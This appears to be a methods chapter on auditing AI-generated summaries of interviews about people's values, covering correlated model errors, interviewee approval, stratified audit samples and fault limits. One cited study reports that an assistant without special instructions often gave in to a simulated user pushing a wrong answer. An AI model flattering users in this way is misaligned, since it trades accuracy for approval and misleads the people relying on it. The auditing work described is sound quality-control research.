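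The frontier models in the Hossain study show how weak agreement can be. Each was wrong about 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, two models that agreed would be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, they would be wrong in about 5%. Adding models doesn't fix this. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent errors would have made that figure about 0.02%. (Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so some of those errors are debatable.)

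Two summaries can look nearly complete together when the summarizers tend to omit the same items. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice, multiplying the sizes of the two catches, and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Suppose a researcher uses this method to estimate the number of vital items in an interview that has 100, and each summarizer keeps 80. If the omissions are independent, both summarizers keep 64 of the items, and the estimate is correct: 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. If $\rho$ is 0.5, both keep 72 and the estimate falls to 89. The two summaries together contain 88 items, so the researcher would conclude that about one is missing when 12 are.

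A project can avoid this mistake by measuring $\rho$ on a few interviews that do have item lists. Say that 50 lists contain 300 vital items, each summarizer drops 60 of them, and both drop the same 36. Then $p$ is 0.2, the rate of shared omissions is 0.12, and

$$\rho = \frac{0.12 - 0.2^2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5.$$

The calculation should include only vital items. Two good summarizers will both leave out trivia, and counting those omissions would raise $\rho$ even though neither has made an error. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the second summary reveals only 16% of the first one's omissions, and the project should try a different model or pay a person to write more of the second summaries.

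## Checks by interviewees and human auditors

When several models share an error, a person has to find it. The interviewee is the obvious person to ask, because she knows best what she meant. But people often approve inaccurate descriptions of themselves, so a project also needs auditors who compare some of the summaries with the full transcripts.

### What 20 people thought of an AI's account of their values

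In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people, most of them in their early twenties, chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to act like a good friend and did not mention values in the instructions. The chats were casual, so people revealed their values mostly in passing. In a two-hour session afterward, the participants judged AI's interpretations of their messages.

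The interviewees first looked at a graph that sorted the topics of their chats by area of life and linked each topic to the messages behind it. They gave it an average of 3.95 out of 5 for how accurately it represented their values.

Next they read four unlabeled answers to each of five questions, all written by AI as if the participant were speaking. One answer drew on the chats and another on the participant's scores on a Schwartz values questionnaire. The other two were decoys, based on random values and on the opposite of the participant's views. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"):

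| Basis of the answer | What the wealthy owe society | Community or individual freedom | Questions participants chose themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers based on random values were unrelated to the participant, yet their average rating was about 3.5, above "a little like me" (3). Some people gave them middling scores because the answers were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone. Without a decoy for comparison, researchers could mistake a rating like that for partial success.

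Finally, the participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either. One was based on their own answers to a 57-question questionnaire, and the other on answers an AI gave on their behalf, using only the chats. Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the chart based on their own answers. The AI's answers were within one point of theirs 63.6% of the time, but two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time. The AI also tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition, which is the kind of pattern a test for drift is meant to detect.

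The participants then read the AI's reasons and explained the mismatches:

| Explanation | Example | Would checking the transcript reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chats covered only part of the person's life | One woman said she had shown Day only small parts of herself | No, the rest isn't in the transcript |
| The AI treated silence as not caring | It gave national stability 2 out of 6 because the subject never came up; the participant had given it 5 | Yes, no line supports the claim |
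| The AI made too much of a detail | It cited a cheap kebab as evidence that a man didn't care about being wealthy | Yes, the line doesn't support the claim |
| The AI confused two similar things | It took a woman's private embarrassment for concern about her public image | Probably, but this takes judgment |
| The participant misread the questionnaire | One woman realized that she had misunderstood questions about leadership | No, the error is in the questionnaire |

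Interviewees can therefore point out gaps in the interview itself, which nobody could find by comparing the summary with the transcript.

### Why approval is weak evidence

One man who had rated national stability 5 out of 6 agreed with the AI's explanation that he never thought about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or, as Yun and colleagues suspect, a fluent explanation may have led him to disown a value he held. Either way, his agreement was not an independent check on the explanation, because he had already read it.

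People also say yes out of politeness or to get a survey over with. For *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans about subjects such as the economy and their jobs. For one group, a bot built on GPT-3 sorted each answer into a category and asked the person whether the category was right. People said yes 92 to 96% of the time, depending on the question, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 61 to 91% of the bot's choices. People chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it applied to 10 to 40% of the answers.

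The coders may have missed some of what respondents meant, but one of the largest gaps (93% against 61%) was on preferred news source, where answers have little hidden meaning. The answers were short and the bot is now old, but people would be just as polite to a newer one.

Accuracy can even lower approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet in two studies with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They were rating a chat assistant, but Ana might similarly prefer a summary that says she learned balance to one that says she would hide a prognosis again.

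A summary's wording can influence readers regardless of its accuracy. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 Australians read two summaries of one medical consultation, and 70.9% said they would rather receive GPT-4's than the clinician's. The readers were not the patient, so their preference doesn't show which summary was more accurate.

People can also fail to notice that someone has reversed their stated views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to flip two of each participant's answers on a paper survey of moral opinions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Correction rates vary a lot between studies. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment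 and 41% in another. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, though 72% of participants missed at least one of three.

*Depolarizing American voters* suggests that its figure may be lower because people who saw the answers on their own paper form assumed they must have meant them, whereas a mistake seemed more plausible in the second experiment, which used a computer. The designs also differed in other ways, but it still makes sense to tell interviewees that a model wrote the summary and that it may well contain errors.

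These catch rates give a rough idea of how much an interviewee's approval lowers the risk of a serious error. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain a serious error and nobody objects to a sound one. If interviewees catch 12% of the errors, they approve about 98 summaries, and 18% of those are wrong. If they catch 61%, they approve about 88, and 9% of those are wrong. Approval then lowers the risk from 20% to somewhere between 9% and 18%.

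Outright copying of the AI's phrases seems less of a problem. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared people's messages with those of an AI agent that helped them reflect, and only 2 of 6,491 overlapped by more than 20%. But a person can accept a phrase without repeating it, as Ana did when she said "I suppose".

### Asking interviewees better questions

Some AI interviews end by asking the participant for a score. In *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025), the interviewer asks how well the conversation describes the person's views, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well), and requests only a number in reply. Scores are useful for comparing interview methods, but they don't let participants make corrections. The participant in the abortion interview answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and a score would have left out her condition.

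Qualitative researchers use a more thorough method called member checking, in which they take their findings back to the people they interviewed. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve interviewees read a 15-page report before a second conversation. For each finding, the researchers asked whether it matched the person's experience, whether anything was inaccurate or overstated, and whether anything was missing. They didn't change any of their interpretations as a result. This may be because the findings were right, or because the people who disagreed with them didn't volunteer.

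For a value interview, the same idea could work like this:

1. Before showing the summary, ask, "What are the two or three things that a summary of this conversation has to include?"
2. Show the summary one claim at a time, and ask whether each is right, overstated or wrong.
3. Ask what is missing.
4. Show the person her own summary among decoys, and ask which is hers.

The opening question matters most because Ana answers it before the summary can influence her. If she mentions prayer and the summary doesn't, comparing the two reveals the omission even if she doesn't notice it.

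When a nurse is asked to pick out her own summary, good decoys are summaries of other nurses with similar views, plus one generic summary about honesty and compassion. All the summaries should be equally flattering and equally long, and none should mention events such as her father's death, which would reveal which summary is hers. With three decoys, a nurse who guesses would be right 25% of the time. If many nurses pick the generic summary, their own summaries probably contain too little that is specific to them.

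A summary of the opposite views is a poor decoy for an ambivalent interviewee. One of Yun's participants gave 6 out of 6 both to an answer in his own voice and to its supposed opposite, and said the two didn't contradict each other.

Researchers can measure how often interviewees catch errors by planting one in some of the summaries, such as "always" in place of "nearly always", and counting how many people correct it. The researchers should reveal the change before the session ends, since people may otherwise come to believe the altered statement.

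When an interviewee objects to a claim in the summary, someone should check it against the transcript. If the transcript doesn't support the claim, the summary was wrong. If it does, the interviewee may have misspoken or changed their mind, and the record should keep both statements with their dates. Remarks first made during the review should be labeled as new. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), four of five interviewees discussed the preliminary findings with the researcher and contradicted or qualified some of them. They also supplied several examples that appear in the paper but not in the original interviews. Several quotations credited to the wrong participant came to light only later, when Claude compared them with the transcripts.

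### Drawing the audit sample

An auditor needs the transcript to check a summary against what the interviewee said. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants ran the interviews through their own AI accounts and submitted 66 AI-written write-ups, but the researchers didn't systematically collect the conversations. They warn against treating the write-ups as evidence of fidelity to those conversations. Interviewees also have to know, before they agree to an interview, that people may read what they say.

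Auditors can rarely check every summary. At half an hour each, checking all 80,508 of Anthropic's interviews from December 2025 would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. Projects instead check an audit sample, a randomly chosen set of summaries that people compare in full with the transcripts. The sample has to be random because summaries picked by hand or volunteered by participants may be better or worse than the rest. The precision of the result depends mostly on the number of summaries audited, so a sample of 200 gives almost as precise a result for a project with 80,000 interviews as for one with 2,000.

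A simple random sample gives every summary the same chance of selection. If automatic checks have already flagged some summaries as suspicious, this wastes effort because the sample will include few of the flagged ones. A stratified sample divides the summaries into groups, such as flagged and unflagged summaries, long and short interviews, or different languages, and draws from each group at random. Auditors can then read a large share of the flagged summaries, as long as they weight each group by its share of all summaries when calculating overall results.

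A project should also create separate strata for people whose views it particularly wants to protect. If only ten of the audited interviews mention religious reasons and auditors find no errors in those ten, the error rate among religious interviewees could still be as high as 26%.

### Transcript first, and two readers

As with the item list, the auditor marks what a summary has to keep before reading the summary. If a fluent explanation can change a man's mind about his own values, one like "her father's death taught her balance" could probably also sway an auditor who never met Ana. The auditor then looks for each vital item in the summary and traces each of the summary's claims to lines in the interview.

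The project also has to define in advance what counts as a fault. Here, a summary is faulty if it omits a vital item, contains an invented position, or misstates whether a conflict is settled.

Ideally, two people audit each summary. Neither should know the other's verdict, which model wrote the summary, or whether the software flagged it, because an auditor who expects a fault is more likely to find one. If they disagree, a third person decides. Geiecke and Jaravel used a similar design, in which two trained sociologists independently judged each of 20 AI-led interviews.

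Having two auditors read the same summaries also helps estimate how many faulty ones a single auditor misses. If each auditor finds 30 faulty summaries and 24 are on both lists, each has caught 24 of the 30 that the other found, or 80%. The true figure is probably lower, because two auditors tend to miss the same faults. Planting faults in some summaries and counting how many the auditors catch gives a second estimate. If a project can't pay two auditors to read the whole sample, it can have both read part of it and apply the estimate to the rest.

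### When auditors find nothing

If auditors find no faults, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose a share $p$ of all summaries is faulty. The chance that $n$ random audits find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n audits find no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no faults in 150 audits, the rate is below about 2%, and with none in 300, it is below about 1%.

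The rule assumes that the auditors would notice every fault. If they catch only 80% of faults, the limit after 150 clean audits rises from 2% to 2.5%. The rule also applies only when they find no faults. One fault in 150 audits raises the limit to just over 3%.

### A worked audit of 2,000 summaries

Suppose a project has summarized interviews with 2,000 nurses, and its automatic checks have flagged 300 of the summaries. Auditors read a random 100 of those and a random 200 of the other 1,700:

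| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Audited | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Found faulty | 40 (40%) | 6 (3%) | 46 |
| Estimated faulty | 120 | 51 | 171 (8.6%) |
| Estimated faulty, if auditors catch 80% | 150 | 64 | 214 (10.7%) |

The estimates apply each group's rate to the whole group, which gives 120 of the 300 flagged summaries (40%) and 51 of the 1,700 others (3%). Dividing 46 by 300 would give 15%, which is far too high because the auditors deliberately read so many flagged summaries.

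To get the 95% range, start with each group's share of all summaries, 0.15 and 0.85. The variance of a rate $p$ estimated from $n$ audits is $p(1-p)/n$, and each group's variance counts in proportion to the square of its share:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{0.15^2 \times \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + 0.85^2 \times \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.0126$$

The range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 8.6% ± 2.5 percentage points. That is roughly 6% to 11%, or about 120 to 220 summaries.

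Two thirds of the variance comes from the unflagged summaries, where the estimate depends on only six faults. Finding six faults is compatible with anything from about 20 to 110 faulty summaries among the 1,700 unflagged ones. Faults are much easier to find among the flagged summaries, but auditing only those would miss about 30% of all faults. For 300 audits in total, auditing 100 flagged and 200 unflagged summaries is close to the most precise split possible.

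If auditors catch only 80% of faults and would be expected to find 171, the true number is 171 / 0.8, or about 214. Dividing the range by 0.8 in the same way gives roughly 8% to 14%. This correction assumes that the auditors never mark a sound summary as faulty, which the third reader helps to ensure.

### How Anthropic has validated its own summaries

*Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes Anthropic's stratified audit of an earlier tool that analyzes how people use Claude. Reviewers read 200 conversations, half selected at random and half drawn from those that safety software had flagged as potentially harmful. They judged Claude's summary accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones.

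The paper reports a combined accuracy of 96%, which gives flagged and random conversations equal weight. If flagged conversations are a small part of real traffic, as seems likely, overall accuracy is closer to 93%. The 7% error rate for random conversations is based on only 100 of them, so its 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 14%.

The most common error was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several subjects. Claude typically focused on the more harmful requests. Value interviews cover several subjects by design, and their summaries are much longer than Clio's descriptions of what a user wanted, so 93% is probably too optimistic for these summaries.

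Tamkin and colleagues also tested a model that screens descriptions for private details. They inserted made-up private details into about half of 1,237 descriptions, and the model classified 98% of the whole set correctly. The same method would work for testing a model that checks value summaries, with invented positions inserted instead of private details.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports how often Claude agreed with human labelers, against the company's threshold of more than 80%. Three people labeled 11 conversations, discussed their disagreements, and then labeled 100 conversations independently. Claude agreed with them 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted something written.

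Practicing on a few cases first is worth copying, but the threshold isn't suitable for value summaries. It is based on raw agreement, which can be high by chance. If only one conversation in ten contained pushback, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The conversations also weren't a random sample, because they came from users who chose to share them, for example by sending feedback. Most importantly, a label is much simpler than a summary. A project that accepted value summaries at 80% accuracy could have faulty summaries for 400 of its 2,000 nurses.

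### Deciding what to do with the summaries

A project should set its limits before the audit, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds. No study has established what the limits for value summaries should be, and they depend on the use. A research report can survive errors that would be unacceptable in training data, because readers can question a report and its authors can correct it. These limits seem like a reasonable starting point:

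| Fault | Limit for a research report | Limit for training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented position | 3% of summaries | 1% |
| Missing vital item | 8% | 4% |
| Conflict wrongly settled or invented | 5% | 2% |
| Any of these | 10% | 5% |
| Drift | Smaller than any difference the report discusses | None found by a test large enough to detect a small shift |

Invented positions have the strictest limit because they attribute views to people who don't hold them. The project should compare each limit with the top of the 95% range, after correcting for faults that auditors miss. Strict limits therefore require many audits. Showing that fewer than 1% of summaries contain an invented position takes at least 300 audits that find none.

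The nurse project's summaries are not good enough for a report because the corrected range for their fault rate reaches about 14%, although the estimate of 8.6% would be acceptable. Repairing them is the remedy that takes the least work. Auditors read the remaining 200 flagged summaries and fix the faults they find, which brings the number of repaired summaries to about 120. Of the estimated 214 faulty summaries, about 94 remain, or 4.7% of all the summaries. Even if the fault rate among the unflagged summaries is at the top of its range, only about 8% of all the summaries would still be faulty. The summaries are now good enough for the report if they also meet the limits for each kind of fault, but they are not good enough for training.

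Correcting summaries individually works when their faults have little in common. If many summaries share a fault, such as replacing an unresolved conflict with "balance", the project should change the prompt or the model and rerun everything. The processing costs little. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations with the models of the time. The human work costs more, because people must audit a fresh random sample after every rerun. Reusing the old sample would test the new prompt on the same summaries it was written to fix.

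Researchers should reread the transcripts for some questions, even when the summaries pass. If a decision depends on the 20 nurses who pray, someone can read all 20 interviews in a day or two. Researchers should also return to the transcripts when a conclusion depends on exact wording, or when a summary is too short to hold all the vital items.

The project should keep the summaries out of training if they show drift that reruns haven't removed. A model trained on them would learn its own habits as if they were nurses' values, and this would be hard to undo. A single interview should be left out if its transcript is missing, or if the interviewee disputes the summary and nobody can resolve the dispute. Leaving out one of 2,000 nurses would change the data very little, unless she is one of the few who pray.
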